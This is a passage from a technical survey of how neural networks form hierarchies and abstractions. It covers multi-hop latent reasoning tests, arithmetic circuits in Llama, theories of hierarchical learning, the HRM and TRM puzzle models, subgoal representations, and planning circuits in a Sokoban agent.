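One possible reason is the order of the layers. A transformer has to look up Russ's spouse before it can look up the spouse's birthplace. If the birthplace is available only in layer 10 and the model doesn't find the spouse until layer 20, it can no longer look up the birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in one model the steps happen in the right order, with the intermediate answer becoming readable by layer 5 and the final answer starting to become more likely in the layers after that.

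The order in which the layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation, because if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first kind of fact into the early layers and the second kind into later ones, and the models still failed. The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, with one from their original training, such as who created Python. The complete failure on two invented facts may therefore reflect how fine-tuning stores new facts, rather than a general inability to take two steps.

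Models trained from scratch also show modest results. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on what it describes as arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt lists three people's birth years, followed by three other people who were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The best models reached only about 50%, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

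The strongest commercial models do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a LessWrong post, tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without any written reasoning. The questions combine real facts in unusual ways, and always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

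| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. A more recent post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, suggests that this limit is now higher. It compares two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, including a series in which each question adds a step to the previous one. The simplest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The longer questions describe Belgrade indirectly.

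| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This is an informal test with 20 to 50 attempts per question, but the difference between the models is large. Astra's accuracy also falls as the chain gets longer, which we would expect if it has to take the steps. The drop is small between the second and third rows, perhaps because Ulm and the Danube are so closely associated that the extra step is easy. These results make it likely that Astra combines several facts internally, but they don't show where or how, because they concern only its answers.

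### Addition by rules of thumb or by a shared procedure

A language model might do arithmetic without the intermediate steps it seems to require. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or memorised answers. They found a small set of important neurons, each responding to a simple numerical pattern and raising the scores of answers that fit it. For 27 + 64, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 85 to 95, and another might raise the scores of answers that end in 1, so that only 91 gets both increases. On this account, the neurons contribute in parallel, and none of them has to compute the sum.

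Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found more organisation in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, they asked the model questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama seems to treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and then convert 14 to February. It seems to do this rather than move six places around a circle, even though language models often place months on a circle, as they do weekdays.

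Distributed alignment search located the addition. Up to the feed-forward block in layer 18, swaps could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with over 95% accuracy. After that block, swaps of the starting month worked far less often, and swaps of the result began to work. The pattern was nearly the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, even though each search was trained separately.

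If the model computes 14, the researchers should be able to move that number between tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model never answered with a month. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those where it answered 114 instead of 14.

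The second experiment is especially convincing because it separates sums that lead to the same month. Three and fifteen both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the swap. A model that worked only with positions on a twelve-month circle could not have distinguished them. On month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had still computed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of the swaps, so it apparently failed when converting the sum into a month.

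#### Clocks instead of columns

The addition itself doesn't resemble the written method that children learn. Llama represents a number $n$ by its position on several circles, which work like clocks with different numbers of hours. On a clock with $T$ hours, the position is

$$\big(\sin(2\pi n/T),\; \cos(2\pi n/T)\big)$$

Feucht and colleagues found clocks with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 hours. The 10-hour clock gives a number's last digit, and the 2-hour clock shows whether the number is odd or even. The numbers 14 and 24 are in the same place on the 10-hour clock but on opposite sides of the 20-hour one, so several clocks together can identify a number. None of this requires a carried 1, which may be why earlier searches for a carry variable in the same model did so poorly.

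They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward block. The neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum for one clock. Moving the clocks to a different number also changed the month Llama gave, but the researchers had to make the signal ten times its usual strength, so this is weaker evidence than the swaps.

The two accounts of arithmetic may be more similar than they sound. Someone who looked at a single neuron in the group for the 10-hour clock could reasonably describe it as a rule of thumb about last digits. The group as a whole computes something more general, for months and hours as well as plain numbers. However, this evidence comes from one model and fairly small sums, and it doesn't rule out narrower rules elsewhere, such as in the unreliable step from 30 to a month.

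The circle of months that researchers noticed first is real but misleading, because the addition does not happen there. Probes could find the circle at the word for the month throughout the network, but at the position where the model gives its answer, they could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the sum was complete.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem step by step across its layers, a problem with more steps should need more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) and found no evidence that the models used more of their depth to combine partial results when questions had more hops. Layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than layers in the first half, and skipping them had much less effect on later computations.

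They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a deeper model from those of a shallower one. Layers matched best when they were the same fraction of the way through each network. This suggests that the deeper model spreads the same kinds of computation over more layers, instead of using the extra ones for additional steps.

Llama's computation from August to 14 to February doesn't contradict this result. It shows that the model can perform two steps in order, but each step happens at a fixed place in the network. Csordás and colleagues instead tested whether models use more layers for longer problems. The models may also combine partial results in a way that their measurements missed.

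The results with filler text suggest that depth is not the only limit. Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions rose from 46% to 60% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. The numbers are the same for every question, so the model can't use them to write down a partial result. In a standard transformer, they add positions for parallel computation without adding layers.

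*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes Astra as a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers more than once, and suggests that this explains its success. Looping may give Astra an advantage over the older models by addressing the ordering problem, since a fact stored too early to be useful on the first pass would be available on the second. But the post's evidence comes only from Astra's answers, and a swap like the one from Texas to California would be a much better test.

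## Why training produces hierarchy, and when it does not

Several theories explain why gradient descent can produce hierarchies even though the loss doesn't directly reward them. Each describes a network and a dataset simple enough that researchers can work out what training will do. Most also imply conditions under which a hierarchy won't form.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones, such as between birds and fish. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed that a very simple neural network does the same, and derived the reason mathematically.

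Their network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. Its prediction is $\hat{y} = W^2 W^1 x$, where $x$ identifies an item and $\hat{y}$ lists the item's properties. One of their datasets has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four share one property, the two animals share a second (they can move), and the two plants share a third (they have roots). Each item also has one property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly.

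Any table of items and properties is a sum of patterns, most of which contrast some items with others. Each pattern's strength is its singular value, $s$, which we can find here by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. The contrast between animals and plants therefore has $s^2 = 3 + 2 - 1 - 1 = 3$, and the contrast between canary and salmon has $s^2 = 3 - 2 = 1$. Nava and Wyart's argument about word co-occurrence uses the same arithmetic.

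Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a pattern so far. If the weights start out small, it grows according to

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall speed of training. Growth depends on $a$ itself because each layer affects the output only through the other layer, and both start near zero. The result resembles compound interest, with a higher rate for stronger patterns. A network with one layer of weights instead follows $\tau\, db/dt = s - b$, which has no compounding.

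Starting from a small strength $\epsilon$, the two-layer network learns a pattern in a time of about $(\tau/s)\ln(s/\epsilon)$, and the one-layer network in about $\tau \ln(s/\epsilon)$. With $\tau = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, and leaving out a scale factor in the original data, this gives:

| Pattern | Singular value | Learning time, two layers | Learning time, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
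| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary against salmon, oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks can represent exactly the same functions, but the one-layer network learns everything at about the same time, while the two-layer network learns in stages, from broad to fine.

Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. For example, when the network has learned only what all four items share, it assigns a value of 0.25 to "a salmon can fly", because one of the four items can fly. After it learns to separate animals from plants, the value rises to 0.5, because one of the two animals can fly. The value drops to 0 only when the network separates the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such mistakes to children's belief that worms have bones, and prove that the one-layer network never makes them.

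They also proved that broader distinctions have larger singular values whenever the data come from a branching process like evolution, in which features pass down a tree and occasionally mutate. But the order of learning depends on the size of each pattern's singular value, not on its place in the tree. If the categories at a middle level are unusually different from each other, the network learns them first.

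Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose a feature occurs with probability $p$ in a category's items and $q$ elsewhere. With $K_o$ items and $K_f$ features in the category, out of $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features overall, the network learns the category only if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} > 1$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26 and passes. A category with 30 of each scores 0.71, so the network never learns it.

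In this model, the hidden layer represents each pattern with a strength of $\sqrt{a}$, while the output depends on it with a strength of $a$. The network therefore can't form a distinction without also using it, though this isn't necessarily true of a large nonlinear network.

### Why depth helps with nested rules

The order in which a network learns things doesn't explain why deep networks suit hierarchical data. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied why they do with an artificial task, the random hierarchy model. The model generates each input by replacing a class label with a group of $s$ high-level features, much as "portrait" might become a face and a background. It then replaces each feature with a group of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. Each label or feature can be replaced by any of $m$ interchangeable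 groups, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. The network receives only the bottom row of $s^L$ symbols and has to predict the class.

Take 8 classes, 8 synonyms for everything, groups of two and three levels. Each input is 8 symbols long, and there are $8^8$, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Deep networks learned the task from roughly

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes. Here that is $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$. A fourth level would raise the requirement only eightfold, to 32,768, while the number of possible inputs would rise to $8^{16}$, or about 280 trillion. In tests with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all the possible inputs.

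Deep networks can learn from so few examples because they can learn which pairs of symbols are synonyms. Two pairs that stand for the same feature occur equally often with each class, so a network can use these frequencies to identify them. It can then treat each pair as one feature, which shortens the input from 8 symbols to 4, then 2, then 1.

The formula comes from estimating how many examples are needed to distinguish these statistics from random noise. If $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level, the differences between groups that are not synonyms have a relative size of about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$. With $P$ examples, the noise has a relative size of about $\sqrt{n_c m v/P}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$.

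Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether trained networks ignore the difference between synonyms. They replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and compared the resulting change in each layer's activations with the change between two unrelated inputs. The second layer stopped responding to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms at about the number of training examples the formula predicts. Layers from the third onward also stopped responding to swaps of synonyms one level up, and the pattern continued at higher levels. This is a hierarchy of abstractions in a strict sense, because each layer discards distinctions that don't affect the answer.

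There are two ways to make the advantage disappear, even when the network's layers match the levels of the task:

- **Keep the hidden layers from learning features.** Researchers can set up training so that it barely changes the hidden layers, which they call the lazy regime. Deep networks then need exponentially many examples.
- **Remove the local clues.** Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task in which no group of symbols was more common in one class than another. Deep networks stayed close to guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest case is deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where a part of the string reveals nothing about the answer.

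Hierarchical data and a deep network therefore produce hierarchy only when the parts also give some hint of the answer on their own, as a wheel does for a car. Real images usually meet this condition, but they also contain ambiguous parts, which the random hierarchy model excludes by assuming that no group of symbols can stand for two different features. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) notes that the gap between deep and shallow networks was a conjecture based on experiments and heuristic arguments.

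### Directions that hold across contexts

Suppose a network represents the difference between squares and circles as a direction. The direction is more useful if it is the same for red shapes and blue ones. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure this with the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between the direction for red shapes and the direction for blue shapes. They call $\alpha$ "abstraction" and solve exactly for how it changes during training in a simple linear network.

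The similarity falls below 1 when the representation also has a pattern that mixes the two properties, with red squares and blue circles on one side and blue squares and red circles on the other. Let $\nu$ be the strength of this mixed pattern divided by the strength of the pattern for shape alone. Then $\alpha = (1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$. With one hidden layer, the value at the end of training depends only on the inputs ($\nu_x$) and the answers the network learns to give ($\nu_y$):

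$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

For example, if $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 1/4$, the shape directions are perpendicular in the raw inputs and have a similarity of 0.6 in the answers. In a network with one hidden layer, their similarity in that layer is 0.33. With six hidden layers, it reaches 0.53 in the last one. Adding more layers brings it closer to 0.6, because depth moves the last layer's representation towards the answers. If the answers were less abstract than the inputs, adding layers would make that representation less abstract.

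If a network starts with very small weights and the combined data favour the shape pattern ($\nu_x\nu_y < 1$), its similarity rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. Someone who inspected the network during this plateau could easily mistake the near-perfect abstraction for a permanent result.

Results from small image networks matched the predictions about depth and starting weights. The theory also implies that common nonlinear steps make directions less consistent. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, by changing one such step to pass its input through unchanged. The directions for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, became more consistent, but probes improved by only about one percentage point on average.

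This is a theory of abstraction more than of hierarchy. Shape and colour are independent properties, and neither contains the other. The theory could help explain why a single direction for "mammal" works for both dogs and whales, but not how a network comes to represent mammals as a kind of animal.

### Large-scale structure in the training data

In all these theories, hierarchy comes from the data, so changing the data's structure should change what the network represents. *Transformers Represent Causal Abstractions*, from 2025, tests this with a hidden Markov model, a process whose unseen state changes at random with fixed probabilities and produces visible symbols. The experimenters varied how much large-scale structure the process had, meaning how useful a coarse description of it was. They trained a transformer on the symbols and found that the representations in its residual stream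 changed systematically as this structure varied. They call the evidence preliminary, and it concerns whether abstractions form, not whether the model uses them.

*Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did intervene on representations. The researchers trained three-block transformers to fill in hidden squares on small boards. The boards contained objects made from fixed arrangements of symbols, and some of these objects combined to form larger ones. The networks received no labels for the objects. In the middle of the network, activations for different symbols with the same role temporarily moved close together, so later layers could treat them alike. When the researchers manipulated these representations, the network's decisions changed accordingly. Their evidence that the representations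 also had a hierarchy of parts and wholes was only qualitative.

### When a surface rule fits just as well

Suppose a network learns to turn statements into questions from examples such as "The dog can swim" and "Can the dog swim?" It could learn to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Only the second rule depends on the sentence's grammatical structure. The rules disagree on "The dog that can swim will sleep", where the first gives "Can the dog that swim will sleep?" and the second gives "Will the dog that can swim sleep?" If the training data contain no sentences like this, both rules fit the data perfectly.

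Earlier studies concluded that transformers lack a human-like preference for the hierarchical rule. Murty and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that those studies may have stopped training too soon. They trained transformers on ambiguous data and tested them on sentences where only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer. Performance on these sentences could keep improving long after it had levelled off on ordinary new sentences.

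They call this structural grokking. The network first generalises by the surface rule and only later by the hierarchical one, whereas in ordinary grokking it first memorises its training examples and begins to generalise much later. Developers often stop training when the score on held-out data stops improving. Here that would leave them with the wrong rule, and they couldn't tell from the score, because the held-out data are as ambiguous as the training data.

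*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) notes that earlier work credited either the architecture or the training objective for hierarchical generalisation, and argues that the training data also drive it. The paper describes this generalisation as unstable, so even long training doesn't guarantee that a network learns the hierarchical rule.

These tests all measure only a network's answers. A network that passes has generalised as if it used a tree, but it might use another method that gives the same answers, as the bracket-matching transformers did and language models may do in arithmetic.

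### Levels built into the architecture

If training doesn't reliably produce a hierarchy, designers can try to build one in. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, did this with a small network for puzzles, known as HRM. It has 27 million parameters and two modules that each keep an internal state. The low-level module updates its state several times, and the high-level module then updates once:

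$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + x) \quad \text{several times, then} \quad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L)$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, and the network computes its answer from $z_H$. An outer loop repeats the whole process up to 16 times to refine the answer. Wang and colleagues say the slow module handles "abstract planning" and the fast one handles detailed computation, a division of labour they modelled on the brain. HRM scored 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

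In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that HRM did work, scoring 32% on the hidden tasks. But when the researchers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged, the score came within about five points of HRM's. Even that gap may partly reflect HRM's extra computation.

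The outer loop mattered much more. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the performance also came from training on worked examples of the test tasks. With only those examples, HRM still scored 31%. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the high-level module, enlarged the low-level one to eight layers, and got similar results.

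#### Two states without two levels

A simpler successor complicates the picture. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with one tiny network, the Tiny Recursive Model or TRM. It still has two states, but treats one as the current answer and the other as working memory. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, the number of states made a large difference:

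| Design | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM (two modules, two states) | 55.0% |
| TRM (one network, two states) | 87.4% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with additional states | 77.6% |

Overfitting is a better explanation for the drop from 87.4% to 71.9% than a need for two levels. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found that a plain one-state model solved over 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of new ones. They suspected that the second state helps mainly because it changes slowly and delays the answer, which makes memorisation harder.

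A test of this used a single state whose entries change at different speeds, and read the answer only from the slower half. With the same number of parameters and amount of computation, this model scored 3.8 points higher than TRM on Sudoku and did about as well on mazes. The network therefore doesn't need separate states for planning and detail. But this model still has fast and slow parts, so the result isn't evidence against the idea that different timescales help.

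*Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) added an intermediate level to three models of this kind and found no consistent benefit. But with a limited computing budget, every version solved almost no puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about whether the extra level helps.

#### What the two modules do

HRM might still use its levels as its designers intended, even if it doesn't need them to perform well. Rodrigues and Kang tested this in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) by changing each state separately. In Sudoku, the high-level state held the developing solution. Freezing it after the start lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state had almost no effect.

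In mazes, by contrast, the low-level state carried the developing path, although the design assigns planning to the high-level state. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onwards. The same swap in the high-level state had little effect until the final step, when the model reads out its answer.

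HRM doesn't seem to plan in the ordinary sense either. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that its updates can settle into any of several stable states, some of which correspond to wrong answers. HRM usually stays in the first one it reaches, which they call guessing.

Rodrigues and Kang also found a familiar gap between what a network encodes and what it uses. Probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the rules for its row, column or box, information a solver would need, but removing the probes' directions did no more damage than removing random ones. Sparse autoencoders didn't isolate the important information either. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features. Removing an entire state did far more damage, so HRM depends on its states, but apparently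 not on any small set of directions that these methods found.

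## Goals and plans that span many actions

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a slow state and a fast state by design. A network without this division could still learn to keep one goal fixed while it chooses many actions, which researchers call temporal abstraction.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a temporally abstract action, called an option, is a reusable routine such as "go to the key". It has one rule for choosing each move and another for deciding when to stop. Options can greatly reduce the number of possibilities an agent has to explore. An agent that chooses among four directions 20 times in a row has $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, possible sequences. If it already has routines for reaching four different objects, it has only four choices.

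A network can represent a goal without pursuing it, as a chess commentator can work out White's plan without playing White's moves. A network pursues a goal only if its representation of that goal helps select its own actions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that predicts which goal another agent will pursue. Its developers can edit the desires and beliefs it attributes to that agent and check whether the prediction changes to match. The network uses its representation of the goal only to make predictions.

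This distinction is harder to draw for a network that learns by imitation, because its predictions become its own actions when it plays. Encoding that the player is heading for a blue square may make the network itself move towards blue. Experimenters can also push it towards blue, but this shows only that it can go there.

### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict agents' next actions and observations. The training data contained only observations and actions, with no rewards or goal labels, so the networks had to infer the agents' goals. In one environment, an agent moved around a 7 × 7 grid with walls and eight coloured squares, and had to visit certain colours in order. The colours came in four fixed pairs,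 and each pair counted as a subgoal. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to coloured squares by controlling its eight joints.

Linear probes could partly recover the current subgoal in the grid world. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers of a six-layer transformer to about 50% from the middle layers onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent heading for red may start with the same moves as one heading for green. The probes became more confident as the agent moved and its goal became clearer. They still worked well at the last layer, although their accuracy dipped there in the networks trained longest.

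To test control, the researchers froze the network and trained a separate linear controller for each subgoal $g$. The controller changes the residual stream $e$ at one layer:

$$e \leftarrow e + U^{(g)} e$$

The researchers used the correct subgoal labels to train the matrices $U^{(g)}$, then switched on the controllers in the order a new task required. In the grid world, the training tasks had three subgoals and the test task had six. None of the test task's transitions between subgoals occurred in training. The controlled networks still had a high success rate, both in the grid world and with the robot.

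Control worked best near the middle of the network, even though the subgoal remained readable until the end. The later layers may turn the subgoal into a particular move, so changing the subgoal near the output would come too late. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar gap. A probe was most accurate at reading whether the model favoured the short or the long term at layer 26 (99.2%), but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22.

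Each controller applies the same matrix throughout a subgoal, so most of the skill of walking and avoiding walls must come from the frozen network. The network therefore has routines that a simple signal can activate. But the experimenters trained that signal to produce the behaviour and decided when to send it, so the controllers don't establish that the network uses its own encoding of the subgoal. An interchange intervention on that encoding would be stronger evidence. The network probably does use the encoding, since knowing the subgoal helps to predict the next move.

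### Finding the subgoals without labels

Kobayashi and colleagues then built a metacontroller, a second network that had to discover the subgoals and work out when to switch between them. It works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the activations for a whole recorded sequence, including the future, and proposes a short code $\tilde{z}_t$ at each time step.
2. A gate $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the new code to accept.
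3. A decoder turns the resulting code $z_t$ into a controller matrix $U_t$, which changes the frozen network's activations.

The gate moves the old code some or all of the way towards the new one:

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \beta_t \odot (\tilde{z}_t - z_{t-1})$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. At 0, the gate keeps the previous code. At 1, it replaces the code completely. The gate itself uses only past and present information, so it can still run when the future is unknown.

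Training rewards accurate predictions of the next action and penalises the amount of information in the proposed codes. The loss does not explicitly reward infrequent switching, but the gate learned to stay near 0 most of the time and jump to about 1 when the expert agent moved on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the match between these jumps and the true subgoal changes as essentially perfect.

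The codes also worked outside the sequences they came from, though less reliably. The researchers took codes that had led the robot to a particular colour and inserted them partway through runs on new boards. This raised the share of runs that reached the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For a transition between colours that never occurred in training, the share rose from 10% to 24%.

The method failed when the researchers trained the base network and the metacontroller together. The gate then usually switched only once, at the very beginning. A likely reason is that a base network that can still change may learn to produce a sequence of actions from a single code, so the codes no longer have to correspond to subgoals. With a frozen base network, predictions improved sharply at a particular amount of information, and at that point the switches lined up with the subgoals. This pattern disappeared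 with joint training, even for the robot, whose base network had started from its pretrained weights.

This is good evidence that training on prediction alone had organised the frozen network's activations around subgoals. The researchers added the gate, but when it opened depended on structure already in the base network.

### Reinforcement learning on internal goals

The next test used tasks that rewarded the agent once, and only if it completed every subgoal in order. Sampling actions from the pretrained network succeeded about once in a million tries, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to learn from.

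Kobayashi and colleagues' alternative, internal reinforcement learning, replaces the encoder, which had access to the future, with a policy that uses only past and present activations. The policy chooses a code, and the frozen network acts under it until the gate opens again, so the policy makes roughly one choice per subgoal instead of one per move. With four perfect controllers and a gate that always opened at the right time, random choices would complete a six-subgoal task on average once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ tries.

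Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. Within a million episodes, none of these alternatives learned the tasks:

- ordinary reinforcement learning on individual actions
- CompILE, an earlier method for discovering subgoals
- a metacontroller trained together with its base network
- a metacontroller whose gate was always open

The version with the open gate succeeded fairly often at the start but didn't improve. It chose a new code at every step, and an episode could last 100 steps in the grid world or 500 with the robot. A single reward at the end gives little indication of which choices mattered.

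In the finished system, the chosen code directs behaviour over many moves, so the system does use its goal representations. However, the researchers added the part that chooses the code. Without it, the base network mostly reproduced sequences from its training data and didn't explore new combinations of subgoals. The tasks were also small and divided clearly into subgoals, and Kobayashi and colleagues warn against assuming that the advantage would be as large elsewhere.

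### Plans in a Sokoban player

Game-playing agents are one case where nobody adds a controller. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network has no separate model of the game's rules to search with. Its three layers run three times before each move, and each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square on the board.

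The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes for a square used only that square's 32 numbers in one layer, but did far better than probes that read the board directly.

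The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and when a route that looked shorter was blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the decoded plan predicted its later moves better. The agent began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the point in training when these plans became readable.

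#### Changing the route

To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares along the short route, and the direction for the desired first move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

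| Layer edited | Agent's route | Same edit with random directions | Box's route | Same edit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random directions varied widely between sets, so their averages are imprecise, but the trained directions were much more effective overall. The researchers supplied only a block on one route and the first step of the other. The network computed the rest, and its decoded plan changed to follow the new route. This is much better evidence of planning than if the edit had specified every move.

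#### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning mechanism in the weights of a similar network. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and many of them correspond to a direction of movement. If the channel for pushing right is strongly active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there.

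Suppose a box is four squares to the left of a target. The plan needs a push to the right from the box's square and from each of the three squares between it and the target. In simplified form, the network finds it like this:

1. **Start at both ends.** The network activates the "push right" channel at the box and just before the target.
2. **Extend the route.** Its weights spread this activity forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet.
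3. **Remove blocked routes.** A wall produces negative activity, which the same weights spread back along the route.
4. **Choose between rivals.** Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections that let the channels suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

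They also tested whether ordinary play depends on the stored plans. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. The network could still recompute each channel's activity from the current board, so this erasure was less disruptive than setting the channels to zero.

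Together with the edits, this is strong evidence that the network uses its own plans. Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers extend the network's abilities. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

Editing the channels gave more control than using earlier probes. Edits to the agent-movement channels produced the intended action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for a probe. For box movement, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

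The network tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make the agent choose a longer one. Although each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, the route channels don't represent length. An agent can therefore behave as if it has a goal, such as saving steps, that it doesn't represent anywhere in its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. There is good evidence that it searches, but whether it is an agent in a stronger sense depends on how "agent" is defined.

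### Goals given in words

When a prompt gives a language model a goal, traces of that goal are easy to find in the model's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal square on a grid written as text. Probes with a hidden layer could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. The decoded goal was, on average, less than two squares from the real one.

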